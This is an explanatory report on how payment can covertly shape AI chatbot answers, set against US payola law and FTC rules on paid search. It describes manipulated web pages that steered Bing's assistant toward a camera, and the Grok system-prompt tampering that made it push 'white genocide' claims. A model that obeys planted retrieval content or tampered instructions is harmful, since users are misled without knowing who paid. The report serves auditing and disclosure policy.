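# Paid influence over AI training data and answers, and the duty to disclose it

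## How payment can reach a model's answers

Paid influence over an AI model is a change in the model's answers that serves someone who paid for it. The payer may be a company that wants chatbots to recommend its product, or a government that wants them to describe its conduct more favorably. Similar payments predate AI. American record companies once secretly paid radio stations to play their songs, a practice known as payola, and US law came to require stations to announce such payments. A station can easily announce that it was paid to play a song, but disclosure is harder for a chatbot because payment can influence a model at several points in its development and operation, most of them far removed from the answer a user reads.

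Payment can influence an AI product's answers through the large language model or through the parts around it. The model is a program that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random according to probabilities it learned from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

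### Where the money can enter

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Someone who wanted to add documents to that collection could pay the developer to include them, pay the owner of a site that developers copy to publish them, or pay a firm to spread them across the web and hope that developers pick them up. Developers themselves already pay for some training material. Klonick and DiResta (2026) report in *Invisible Source Skew* that in August 2026 Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including some 100 million emails, with a bid of $10 million. The sale was not yet final when they wrote.

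What a model learns in pretraining can last as long as the model is in use, and longer if the developer trains a successor on the same documents. A model's answer doesn't show which documents influenced it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public information about training data as limited and inconsistent. Klonick and DiResta write that users have "no ingredient label". Outsiders have to test the effects of planted documents in their own models.

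Fine-tuning shapes how a model behaves by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings. In one common form, people rate the model's answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Someone seeking influence could pay the developer, a contractor that supplies the examples, or the raters. The effect lasts until later training overrides it, and the evidence is in the developer's own files.

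Payment can also affect fine-tuning by accident. In *Advertising in AI systems*, Wu and Bao (2025) describe an assistant that gives sponsored answers and a developer that later trains on users' reactions to them. The model may then keep favouring the sponsor after the contract ends. Removing the sponsored passages from the conversation records creates another problem, because users' replies then refer to things that appear nowhere in the conversation, and the model can learn to make things up. Wu and Bao offer this as a warning and did not test it experimentally.

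Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to read before it answers. Here the circle of people worth paying is wide. *Who Gets Named* (2026) cites a study of 128 brands in twelve markets in which 85.7% of the web addresses that models cited when discussing a brand led to sites the brand did not control. A brand that wants better answers therefore has reason to pay reviewers, publishers and forum writers, or an agency that deals with them. (The figure does not show that any of them took money.)

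A payer can quickly lose what it gains through retrieval. The analytics company Promptwatch found that Reddit, the discussion site, held a steady 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from July 18 to August 7, 2026. Its share began to fall on August 8 and dropped below 1% on August 14. According to Klonick and DiResta, nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Retrieval is easier to trace than training because the assistant often lists its sources and the user can open them, but a cited page may not reveal who paid for it. A payer could also pay the developer to rank a page higher among the candidates. Qiu and Mei (2026) point out in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that an auditor would then need the ranking scores, which outsiders can rarely get.

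A system prompt is a set of instructions from the company running the assistant. The model reads it before the user's message, and the user normally does not see it. Only that company, or someone with access to its software, can sell a line in it. The line affects answers from the next one until the company deletes it. An incident in May 2025 showed how fast this works, though no payment was involved. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other matters. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that directed a specific response on a political topic (Kachwala, 2025, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, Reuters). The change was to the system prompt, and the false statements continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Users noticed because the topic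 was out of place. A line that favoured one airline in answers about flights would attract much less attention.

System prompts are written text, and users sometimes manage to extract them. After the Grok episode, xAI undertook to publish its prompts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity, and to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Other companies that build assistants on OpenAI's models write their own instructions, which the commitment about system messages does not cover.

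An operator could also promote a brand without writing an instruction that a user could extract. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes software that raises the probability of a brand's name after the model has calculated its predictions and before the system picks the next word. Camargo argues that this is feasible but presents no evidence that any major provider does it.

The last entry point is a separate advertising slot, such as a box below the answer. The advertiser pays the company running the assistant, and the effect lasts as long as the campaign. The labeled box is itself the trace of the payment. If the company keeps the slot separate from the answer, the advertisement doesn't change the answer's wording.

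### Three situations that look alike

A user who asks an assistant which camera to buy could see the same warm recommendation of one brand for different reasons. The maker may have paid the developer, the developer may sell the camera itself and favour its own goods, or an outsider may, without the developer's knowledge, have doctored the web pages that the assistant fetched. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which manipulated pages made Bing's assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera.

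Qiu and Mei match each situation with a remedy: disclosure for payment to the developer, competition law for self-preference, and better security against outside steering. This scheme is useful but a little too neat. When a brand pays an agency to fill the web with flattering pages, the model's answers may shift, but the developer has received nothing and has nothing to declare. The brand and the agency are the ones who know about the payment. For the same reason, a developer's promise to carry no advertising cannot rule out paid influence. With self-preference, nobody pays, but the user may be served just as badly.

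An outsider also cannot tell these cases apart by studying answers alone. Camargo gives a short proof that any pattern of answers a model could in principle produce can be reproduced exactly by adjusting its word probabilities, or by using a different model with no adjustment. Even a convincing shift towards one brand does not show whether the training, the instructions or the retrieved pages caused it. To find out, an auditor needs access to the system or an untouched copy for comparison.

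### Paid influence as a difference from a baseline

A famous brand will come up often in anybody's answers, so a high count proves nothing about payment. What matters is how the count would have looked without it. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in this way, as a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. π is the intervention, for instance a paid line in the system prompt, and ∅ means no intervention. The formula takes the chance that the assistant recommends the product with the intervention and subtracts the chance that it does so without it. Their definition also covers self-preference and outside steering. Paid influence is the part that someone paid for, and the same subtraction applies when the payer is a government and x is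 a favourable claim.

Suppose an auditor puts shopping questions to an assistant and collects 100 answers without the paid line and 100 with it. The assistant names the brand in 20 answers without the line and in 35 with it. Subtracting gives an estimated effect of 15 percentage points, but some of that gap could be luck, because the model draws its words at random. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100), or about 6.2 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 27 points. The payment probably had an effect, but the auditor cannot tell whether it was trivial or very large. With 1,000 answers on each side and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 11 to 19 points.

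A single answer is very little evidence of which brands an assistant tends to name. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) asked four assistants the same questions up to ten times each and compared answers given within 24 hours. On average, only 33% to 48% of the brands named in a pair of answers appeared in both, depending on the kind of product.

The calculation also assumes that the 100 answers are independent, which repeated answers to the same question may not be. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) tracked combinations of brand, question and assistant over at least three runs and found that in 77.5% of them the assistant named the brand every time or, more often, never. The two findings can both be true because most brands have no chance of being named for a given question, while the few that do appear in some answers and not others. If the auditor's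 100 answers come from ten questions asked ten times each, they may carry little more information than ten answers, and the true interval is wider than 3 to 27. Adding new questions improves the estimate more than repeating the same ones.

The "do" in the formula also requires the auditor to make the change, rather than merely compare occasions that happened to differ. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compares repeated runs of the same question, using data from the projects of Aiso Boost, the author's own company. When a brand's own site was among the cited pages, GPT named the brand 40 points more often and Gemini named it 49 points more often. Holding the question fixed rules out many other explanations, but chance variation in the search could have brought up both the site and the name. The figures are therefore associations, and the effect of adding the page could be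 smaller.

### What the comparison costs

To test whether a paid line in a system prompt changes the answers, the company running the assistant can delete the line and ask the same questions again. Testing a retrieved page is nearly as easy, since a tester can give a model the same set of pages with and without the paid one. Both tests require a few hundred answers. Testing fine-tuning takes more work, because the developer has to go back to a model saved before that training and repeat the training without the paid examples.

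With pretraining, the baseline is a model trained without the paid documents, and nobody has trained one. The developer would have to repeat all of pretraining to produce it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) reports such a comparison, using 32 copies of GPT-2, a small and old model design. In 24 of them, at step 200 of 9,536, one row of training text was replaced with a row that contained a short passage. The other eight were left unchanged for comparison. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two passages of ordinary prose predicted it measurably better than models that had not, in every paired comparison. By the end of training the difference was too small to detect. This is little reassurance about paid text, because a payer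 would place many copies, and the experiment measured how well the models predicted a passage, not what they recommended. It does show how much training a reliable answer takes. Developers of large models have to rely on mathematical estimates instead, and Speck and Shepard cite earlier work which found that a standard kind of estimate does not match the result of real retraining.

### Four tiers of influence

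The cases so far involve counting brand names. Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, and a brand name is the target only in the lowest tier.

| Tier | What the intervention changes | Example | How an auditor could look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product mention | Which product the answer names | A particular company's software library in code that the assistant writes | Search the answers for the name |
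| 2. Framing | Which category or story the answer brings forward | Advice to buy a good treadmill, which a dominant treadmill maker pays for | Compare with answers made without the payment |
| 3. Redirection of action | What the user or the assistant does next | A travel assistant that searches Expedia and leaves out Booking.com | Work out whether the suggestion caused the later action |
| 4. Shaping of preferences | What the user comes to want over time | A liking for one brand in the assistant's stored memory of a user | Follow users over many conversations |

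The treadmill case shows how framing can promote a product without favouring it over its rivals. If 10 in 100 answers about getting fit suggest a treadmill, and half of those name the dominant maker, the maker appears in 5 answers in 100. A payment that raises treadmill suggestions to 30 in 100 raises the maker's appearances to 15 in 100, even though the assistant still names it in half of the answers that suggest a treadmill. An auditor who checked only for bias between treadmill brands would find none.

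Redirection can shut rivals out. A search engine that favours its own service usually still lists competitors lower down, whereas an assistant that queries only one booking site retrieves no offers from the others. Preference shaping is the least documented tier. Qiu and Mei concede that much of the evidence for tiers above product mentions shows what is possible rather than what companies do.

A "Sponsored" label works for a box below the answer and can work for a product name inside one. It has no obvious place in the treadmill case, where each sentence might have appeared without any payment and the payer bought only a higher chance that such sentences would appear. A payment that acts through training text or a ranking score raises the same difficulty, even when its aim is a plain product mention, because the payer bought no single sentence that a disclosure could attach to.

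## Payola in American radio

A record company that pays for airplay is buying broadcasts of a particular song, so the obvious time for a station to announce the payment is when it plays the song. US law has required such announcements since 1927, but record companies and broadcasters have repeatedly found ways to hide the payments.

### From sheet music to the 1960 amendments

Payola is older than broadcasting. In the late nineteenth century, music publishers paid touring vaudeville performers to sing their songs, because audiences that liked a song would buy the sheet music. *The Ghost of Alan Freed* (Repyneck, 2006) traces later payments to organists who accompanied silent films, then to film studios and, by the 1930s, to bands that played on the radio. Disc jockeys began taking payments in the 1940s. During the 1950s, small independent labels competed with the established companies for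 airtime, and some disc jockeys collected several thousand dollars a year in payola, more than twice their salaries.

Section 19 of the Radio Act of 1927 required stations to announce when they broadcast something in return for money or another benefit, and to name the payer. *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting* (Kielbowicz and Lawson, 2004) traces the idea to a 1912 postal law that required publishers who used subsidized postage to mark paid articles as advertising. The Supreme Court upheld the postal law in 1913 because it only set a condition on the privilege of subsidized postage. The radio rule became section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934, which also created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses stations. Regulators rarely needed the rule at first because most sponsors wanted listeners to know who they were.

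By the 1950s record companies were paying disc jockeys, but section 317 covered only payments to stations. In November 1959 a House subcommittee that had been investigating rigged television quiz shows turned to payola after receiving a letter about it. According to *NAB v. FCC*, an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, the subcommittee heard 57 witnesses over 19 days of hearings, and 335 disc jockeys admitted receiving more than $263,000 in total. That averages about $785 each, counting only what they admitted.

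The two best-known disc jockeys in the hearings fared very differently. Alan Freed, who had helped to popularize rock and roll, pleaded guilty to commercial bribery, and his career was effectively over. Dick Clark, the host of *American Bandstand*, did not admit to any payola and kept his career. Repyneck reports that Clark had connections with six small music publishers and seven small recording companies, among other businesses. A financial stake in a record gives a disc jockey a reason to play it without a bribe. The FCC later proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose their own financial interests, but the industry defeated the proposal, so the rules cover payments from outsiders but not broadcasters' promotion of records in which they have a stake.

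In March 1960 the FCC proposed to apply section 317 to payments that employees received. The radio and television industries objected, and Congress settled the matter itself with the *Communications Act Amendments, 1960* (1960). The amendments rewrote section 317 and created a duty for individuals to report payments, now section 508 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code. (FCC documents often call it section 507, its number in the Communications Act.)

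### What the law requires

Section 317 of the U.S. Code (2019) applies when a station broadcasts something in return for money, a service or "other valuable consideration", even if the payment is indirect or only promised. Congress made an exception for goods and services that a supplier provides free, or nearly free, for use in a broadcast. Without this exception, a station would have to make an announcement for every free record and every borrowed prop. The exception does not apply if the supplier provides the item in exchange for the station mentioning its brand more than the item's use reasonably calls for.

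The House report on the bill used 27 examples to explain where that line falls. Kielbowicz and Lawson give a simple one. A station can accept a free CD from a record company without saying so, but different rules apply if it accepts several copies of the same CD. Presumably the rules differ because a station needs only one copy to play the music, so the others are a gift.

47 CFR 73.1212, the FCC's *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements* (2021), sets the wording of the announcement. At the time of the broadcast, the station must say that the material was sponsored, paid for or furnished, and by whom or on whose behalf. An FCC rule from 1944 already required a station that knew it was dealing with an agent to name the client. For political programs and discussions of controversial issues, the duty applies even when nobody pays, if someone supplies a film, script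 or recording as an inducement to air the program. Ordinary commercials generally need no extra announcement. Reidel (2010) explains the reasoning in *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement*: listeners can tell that McDonald's paid for a Big Mac advertisement, but they cannot tell whether a record company paid for a song.

Because a station can announce only the payments it knows about, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of payments to individuals connected with broadcasts* (Section 508) requires everyone involved to report them before the broadcast. A station employee who accepts money for airplay must tell the station, and so must the person who pays. If the money goes to someone producing a program, the producer and the payer must report it to the producer's employer, to whoever ordered the program or to the station. A company that supplies program material must tell its customer about any payment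 it knows of.

If a record company pays the producer of a syndicated music show to include a song, both must report the payment. The syndicator must pass the information on when it supplies the show, and the station must make the same announcement it would make if it had taken the money itself. Under the U.S. Code, each violation of these rules carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The station also risks FCC sanctions, up to the loss of its license.

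Section 317(c) of the U.S. Code also requires a station to use "reasonable diligence" to get the necessary information from its employees and from others with whom it "deals directly" on a program. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau expects more diligence from a music station that reports its plays to a chart service than from an all-news station, because record companies have more reason to bribe the music station's staff. Such a music station may fall short if it only has employees sign statements that they will not break the payola rules.

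A record company may legally buy as much airplay as a station will sell, as long as the station discloses the payment. In WNYC Studios' *Payola Persists*, the journalist James Surowiecki describes how Avril Lavigne's label bought blocks of time on stations around the country, which then played one of her songs three or four times an hour. He considers this legal practice worse than the payola of the 1950s, which he says at least brought interesting records to the public.

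### Payola as a price for airtime

In *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979), the economist Ronald Coase made the best-known argument for tolerating payola. Sidak and Kronemyer's *The “New Payola” and the American Record Industry* summarizes his argument as saying that a station that plays a song is advertising a record, and payola is the price of the advertisement. Airtime is scarce. Repyneck cites an estimate that a Top 40 station might receive fifty or more new singles in a week and have room for three or four. Coase saw no reason for a record company to spend its limited promotion budget on bad music. The company gains most by paying for songs that listeners will like enough to buy, so a high bid gives the station some information about a song's prospects.

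Coase also argued that established firms had their own reasons for wanting payola stopped. Wright (2006), in *Why Spitzer's Payola Attacks Will Harm Consumers*, lists attempts to stop it in 1890, 1916–17, 1933, 1960 and 1986, all of which the music industry started. Publishers would all save money if they all stopped paying, but each could win sales by secretly continuing to pay. Private agreements kept failing for that reason, and a government ban offered better enforcement. A ban also removed one way for new companies to get their records heard.

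Payola may well have helped small labels in the 1950s. In *Payola*, lecture notes that draw on Coase, Maloney reports that four large companies had 78% of the top-ten hits from 1948 to 1955 and only 34% in 1959. According to an account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Payola II* (2004), Leonard Chess of Chess Records offered Freed part of the songwriting credit on any song in the company's catalog that Freed would promote, and Freed listened to hundreds of recordings before choosing Chuck Berry's first hit, "Maybellene". But rock and roll was arriving at the same time and the small labels were recording it, so payola alone can't explain the change in market share. The "Maybellene" deal also had a cost, since Freed's estate was still collecting royalties on the song decades later.

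Reidel extends the argument with a small model in which a station has room for one song and one advertiser, a burger chain. A country song would bring the chain $10 in extra sales, and a ballad would bring it nothing. Two listeners together value the country song at $15 and the ballad at $16. If musicians cannot pay, the station plays the country song because its advertiser will pay for that one. But the ballad's singer would gain $20 in downloads and a $5 fee from the station, and so could offer up to $25 for airplay. The country singer and the burger chain together could offer only $16. With payola, the station plays the ballad, and the listeners are better off by $1.

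The model shows that a station without payola does not necessarily choose the songs its listeners like best. It does not show that payola generally brings the choice closer to their tastes, because the result depends on the values assumed. If the two listeners valued the ballad at $14 instead of $16, the singer could still outbid everyone else, and the audience would be worse off. Payola favors songs that sell, so it helps listeners only to the extent that the songs that sell better are also the ones they enjoy more.

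### Deception and displaced quality

Critics of payola object most often that it deceives listeners. Eliot Spitzer, who investigated the record companies as attorney general of New York, said that listeners expected stations to choose songs for "artistic merit and popularity" (quoted by the Future of Freedom Foundation). *Rockonomics* (Connolly and Krueger, 2005, quoted by Reidel) compares payola to a professor bribing the editor of a leading economics journal to publish a paper, when readers expect the journal to print the best work. According to Spitzer's settlement with Universal Music, paid plays also distorted the charts. That matters even to people who never hear the station, because they may take a chart position as a sign of what others like.

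Reidel replies that listeners are mistaken anyway if they believe that a commercial station picks songs on merit, since it picks them to attract the audience its advertisers want. That is probably true of many stations, but a listener who knows that a station wants a profitable audience may still not know that a record company paid for a particular play. Coase's argument supports letting record companies pay, but gives much less support for letting them do so secretly. If an announced play is worth less to the company than a secret one, the company may have been paying partly for the listener's belief that nobody had paid, though the announcement also uses up valuable airtime. Wright, who opposed the New York settlements, concedes that deception would justify stricter enforcement of disclosure, but not a ban.

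The other common complaint is that money displaces quality. The Regulatory Review's *Preventing Payola in the Music Industry* (2024) reports the view that pay-for-play leaves fewer opportunities for artists with limited resources. However good its record is, a newcomer can bid high only if it has cash or can borrow it. This is hard to reconcile with the story of small labels in the 1950s, but both may be right about their own period. Chess could offer Freed a share of future royalties, while a label that had to pay cash every week was in a much weaker position against a large company.

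Neither side has strong evidence about how payola affected the music. To show harm, a critic would have to know what stations would have played without the payments. Paid influence on AI models is hard to measure because the same baseline is missing. Wright found no evidence that payola raised prices or lowered quality. Reidel mentions research suggesting that the payola rules reduced variety on the radio. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on settling this, because a listener can want to know who paid even if the song is good.

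### Promoters, settlements and free concerts

After 1960 a record company had good reason not to pay disc jockeys itself. By the 1980s the large labels were hiring independent promoters to get songs on the air and did not need to ask how they did it, which Sidak and Kronemyer call "precautionary ignorance". The labels had trouble checking what their money bought, and promoters took advantage of this. According to Macmillan's *Manipulating Playlists with Payola*, prominent labels were paying promoters up to $80 million a year. A congressional hearing in 1984 found "no credible evidence" of payola, but two years later NBC News reported that some promoters had alleged ties to organized crime, and the major labels ended most of their arrangements with independent promoters.

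The labels did not permanently cut ties with promoters. Techdirt's *How Payola Works Today* describes promoters who took money from the labels and often also charged the stations a consulting fee for advice on what to play. A small label could hire the same promoter and get little for its money, because the promoter knew that the large labels would be back every week with more money and new artists.

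Spitzer's investigation produced the largest settlements for which sums are available here and there in the public record, all with record companies:

Sony BMG settled for $10 million and Warner Music for $5 million in 2005, and Universal Music settled for $12 million in May 2006. The total of $27 million was about a third of what the labels had reportedly spent on promoters in a single year in the 1980s. The companies also agreed to stop paying for airplay.

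The FCC followed with consent decrees, which are negotiated settlements with the force of an FCC order. Its 2007 decrees covered large broadcasters including Clear Channel and Citadel. According to Reidel, such agreements usually required compliance officers, yearly training, a promise to play a minimum number of songs by local and independent artists, and a large "voluntary contribution" to the US Treasury. In return, the FCC normally dropped charges over which the broadcasters could have lost their licenses. By 2010, federal and state agreements of this kind bound more than a thousand stations.

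The most recent case involves free concerts. In January 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn told the FCC that stations were offering artists more airplay if they performed for free, and hinting that those who declined might get less. Within a week, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau warned stations that although artists may perform for free, stations may not secretly trade airplay for the performance. It then investigated iHeartMedia, which the FCC (2026) describes as the largest owner of radio stations in the United States. iHeartMedia denied making any such trade and said that artists performed for the publicity.

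The investigation ended in July 2026 with a consent decree, the FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026). iHeart paid no fine and admitted no violation, as Music Business Worldwide's *iHeartMedia settles FCC ‘payola’ probe at its live music events* also reports. For three years, iHeart must tell artists that performing will not affect their airplay, publish the names of performers at its major events, and report any violation to the FCC within 15 days of discovering it.

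iHeart must also give the FCC figures that earlier payola investigators would have liked to have. For its major events and for events in ten named markets, it has to list the artists it invited, whether they agreed, what it paid them, and how much airplay they received in the three months before and after the performance. The first report with these figures is due in July 2027. A rise in airplay will not prove a trade, because artists often tour when they have a new record out, and the decree itself allows for a "natural increase" around an event. Artists who declined would make a useful comparison. But the decree asks for airplay before and after "the performance", so it is not clear that iHeart must supply figures for them.

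### Foreign governments and the limits of diligence

Payola investigators look for money that passed to a station or its staff. A foreign government that wants to reach American listeners may instead lease airtime through a company whose name doesn't reveal the connection. The FCC's *Sponsorship Identification Requirements for Foreign Government-Provided Programming* (2021) required stations to disclose when a foreign government or its representative had sponsored, paid for or provided a program on leased airtime. A station had to ask the company leasing the time about such ties and check the answer against the Justice Department's list of registered foreign agents and a list kept by the FCC.

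The National Association of Broadcasters sued, and in July 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the database check. Section 317(c) requires a station to get information from its employees and the people it deals with directly. The judges held that the FCC could not add another source to that list, even one a station could search in minutes. The same court had ruled in 1983, in *Loveday v. FCC*, that a station need not investigate whether the organization that supplied a program is its real sponsor.

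The essay in Notice & Comment criticizes the 2022 ruling, arguing that Congress wrote section 317(c) with payola in mind. Asking employees about bribes makes sense because they know whether they have taken one. Asking a foreign government's front company about its connection to that government is close to useless, because the company exists to hide it. This is a persuasive account of why the statute works badly for propaganda. It is less certain that the argument shows the judges misread the statute, since the words "deals directly" contain no exception for foreign governments.

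In 2024 the FCC replaced the database check with a choice of two ways for a station to document that it had made inquiries, and said that the new approach avoided the duty to investigate that the court had rejected. It also clarified that the foreign-sponsor rules do not cover advertisements for commercial goods and services that already fall under the general exemption. The FCC gave stations a reprieve on the day the new record-keeping requirements took effect, according to CommLawCenter's *New Foreign Sponsorship Disclosure Recordkeeping Requirements Become Effective*.

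### What would carry over to a model developer

Much of the radio law would work for AI with little change. A rule for developers could define payment just as broadly, counting free data or computing time that a company gives in exchange for favorable answers. It could require disclosure of the company or government that an agency represents. It could also require payments to be reported before training, as the radio law requires before broadcast. A contractor that writes fine-tuning examples would tell the developer if a brand had paid for some of them, and a publisher would identify the sponsored articles in an archive it licenses.

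The "reasonable diligence" requirement would carry over to AI less well. A developer deals directly with its contractors and with the publishers it pays, but not with the owners of the millions of pages it copies from the open web. A duty worded like section 317(c) would therefore not cover an agency that fills the web with flattering pages about a client. Congress could write a broader duty, since the 2022 ruling concerned the FCC's powers under an existing statute. Developers would then have to look for hidden payers among far more sources than any station has.

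Other parts of payola law depend on the broadcast license. The FCC can get a broadcaster to negotiate because it can threaten the right to broadcast, and the 1913 decision on the postal law rested on a similar bargain, in which publishers accepted a condition in return for cheap postage. An AI developer needs no broadcast license to run a chatbot. Music streaming already raises the same difficulty, because section 317 applies only to broadcast stations. *Pay-to-Playlist* (Buccafusco and García, 2022) examines pay-for-play on streaming services. Outside broadcasting, the main federal protection is the general law against deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

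The radio rules are also designed for broadcasts that air at a known time and that everyone can hear. Anyone can record a station and count how often it plays an artist, but a chatbot gives each user a different answer in private. A developer could still attach a notice to every answer the chatbot gives while a paid line is in the system prompt. No rule that simple would work for a paid document in the pretraining data, because the developer cannot tell which answers it affected.

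## Federal Trade Commission rules on paid search results and sponsored articles

Outside broadcasting, US law has no general rule that a company must announce who paid for the material it publishes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies instead on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Since 2001 the agency has considered how section 5 applies to search engines, online magazines, influencers, product reviews and chatbots. Most of its detailed advice about labels is in documents that have no legal force of their own.

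### The test for deception

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also show that the statement, omission or practice was material, meaning likely to affect what people chose or did. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in comments to the FTC, citing court decisions.

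If a camera maker paid a radio station to recommend its camera, the station would have an explicit duty to announce the payment. If it paid for an AI assistant's recommendation instead, an answer that didn't mention the payment would be deceptive under section 5 only if users would otherwise have assumed that nobody paid. The FTC would therefore have to establish what users expect of the assistant, and the company could reply that everyone expects advertising in a free product. Materiality is usually easier to show because, as the FTC explained on its business blog, people who know that something is an ad may give it less weight or decide not to read it.

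If OpenAI broke its public commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue, the FTC could quote that commitment instead of arguing about what users had assumed. *A view from DC*, an October 2026 column by Zweifel-Keegan, notes that the FTC can also enforce the voluntary commitments that leading AI developers had just made at the White House.

Section 5 prohibits unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test could apply to a paid recommendation of a bad loan or a useless treatment. It fits the camera example less well because a buyer who ends up with the second-best camera has lost little, although the FTC can add up small losses across many buyers.

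### Paid placement and paid inclusion

In July 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group, complained to the FTC that seven companies, including AltaVista, AOL Time Warner and Microsoft, were putting advertisements in their search results without clearly saying so. According to Information Today, the complaint attacked two practices that most major search engines had adopted. Sites paid for a position in the results (paid placement) or for entry into the index of pages that the engine searches (paid inclusion). FTC staff (2002) replied the following June and treated the two practices differently.

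On paid placement, the staff reasoned that users could reasonably take a high position as a sign of relevance, because search engines had historically ranked pages that way. An engine that sold high positions was departing from that practice and needed to label the paid results. Eleven of the seven companies' twelve search sites already separated paid results from the others, but many of their labels were poor. The staff thought "Sponsored Links" was on the right track but found "Products and Services" and "Spotlight" much more ambiguous, since neither phrase indicates that anyone paid.

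The staff cited a survey by Consumers Union, another consumer group, as evidence that users cared. It found that 60% of US internet users had not heard that some search engines charged for prominent positions. Once they knew, 80% said it was important for a search engine to disclose the practice. Clear disclosure would make no difference to 56%, while 30% said it would make them less likely to use the engine and 10% more likely. The survey still supports the case for materiality, because a fact can be material without changing everyone's behavior, and 40% expected disclosure to change theirs. But people's predictions about their own behavior are weaker evidence than observations of how they use search engines.

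The staff were more relaxed about paid inclusion. A site might pay an engine to review its pages sooner, revisit them more often or index pages deeper in the site. If the engine then ranked those pages like any others, users had more to choose from. The staff asked such engines to explain, somewhere easy to find, how the program worked and how it affected the results. A program that distorted the ranking needed a prominent disclosure. An engine that listed only paying sites had to make that clear, because it was really an advertising medium. The staff thought none of the companies that sold inclusion explained it adequately.

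The staff recommended no formal action against the seven companies but said this was not a finding that the practices were legal. Spokespeople for AltaVista, Terra Lycos and AOL responded that their sites already disclosed paid results adequately, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission and Trademark Owners Call for Changes*.

### Training data as a form of paid inclusion

Paying to be in a model's training data looks at first like paid inclusion. The payer buys entry to a collection without any promise about position, and whether a user sees the result depends on the question. The remedy for paid inclusion, a published description of the program, also suits training better than a label on each answer, because a developer may not be able to tell which answers a paid document affected. The description can state who may pay, what kind of material they can add and how much of the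 training data was added this way.

The analogy is weaker for distortion. A search engine can add a page about a camera to its index without changing the formula that ranks pages. The new page may enter in fourth place and move the pages below it down by one, but the other pages stay in the same order. A language model has no ranking formula separate from what it learned from its documents. Training on a paid document changes the model's probabilities and could change answers that contain none of the document's text.

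Paid inclusion, which the FTC staff regarded as potentially useful to searchers, would also work differently in AI training. Indexing a thousand more pages from a camera maker's site lets users find more of the maker's pages, while training a model on them gives it a thousand more chances to learn the maker's claims. The staff wanted search engines to explain how paid inclusion affected their results. An AI developer could not do the same with any precision unless it trained a second model without the paid pages.

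Retrieval is a much closer match because an assistant that searches the web before answering uses an actual index, and a company could pay to enter it or to have its pages refreshed more often. But an assistant usually writes one answer, while a search engine shows a list, so getting into the index may be worth more than it was in 2002. Developers also tend to pay publishers for training data, rather than being paid to include it. If a publisher's archive contains sponsored articles, the sponsors get their text into the model without paying the developer.

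### The 2013 letters and fading labels

After the 2002 letter, some people still wanted the FTC to do more. *Regulation of Paid Listings in Internet Search Engines* (Sinclair, 2004) proposed that the agency take action on paid listings. Later, a journalist who had covered search engines since 1996 complained that the FTC did not seem to be enforcing its own guidelines and asked it to review whether companies were following them (Search Engine Land, *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*).

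In June 2013 FTC staff wrote to seven general search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to 17 of the busiest engines for shopping, travel and local businesses. The FTC said paid results had become harder to distinguish from unpaid ones in recent years. The staff were especially concerned about the ads directly above the unpaid results. Search engines had marked these ads with background shading that many users could hardly see, and some had shrunk the text labels or moved them to places where users might not look.

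FTC staff asked for labels that say unambiguously that a result is an ad, in type large enough to notice. A label should appear above the ads or in the upper-left corner of the ad block, and a search engine should use the same term throughout, according to Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”*. The staff also asked for either clearly outlined shading in a color users can readily see or a prominent border. When an engine reads its results aloud, it should identify the ads loudly and slowly enough for an ordinary listener to follow.

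Advice to label a block of ads in its upper-left corner is hard to apply to a chatbot that mentions a paid hotel halfway through a paragraph. The cover letter to the specialized search engines is more useful. Engle (2013), the FTC official who signed it, asked the companies to make clear when results were "based at least in part on payment" by someone else. Recommendations from a travel assistant that weighs commission along with price and location would fit that description, even if no hotel had paid for a particular sentence.

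### Sponsored articles and sold rankings

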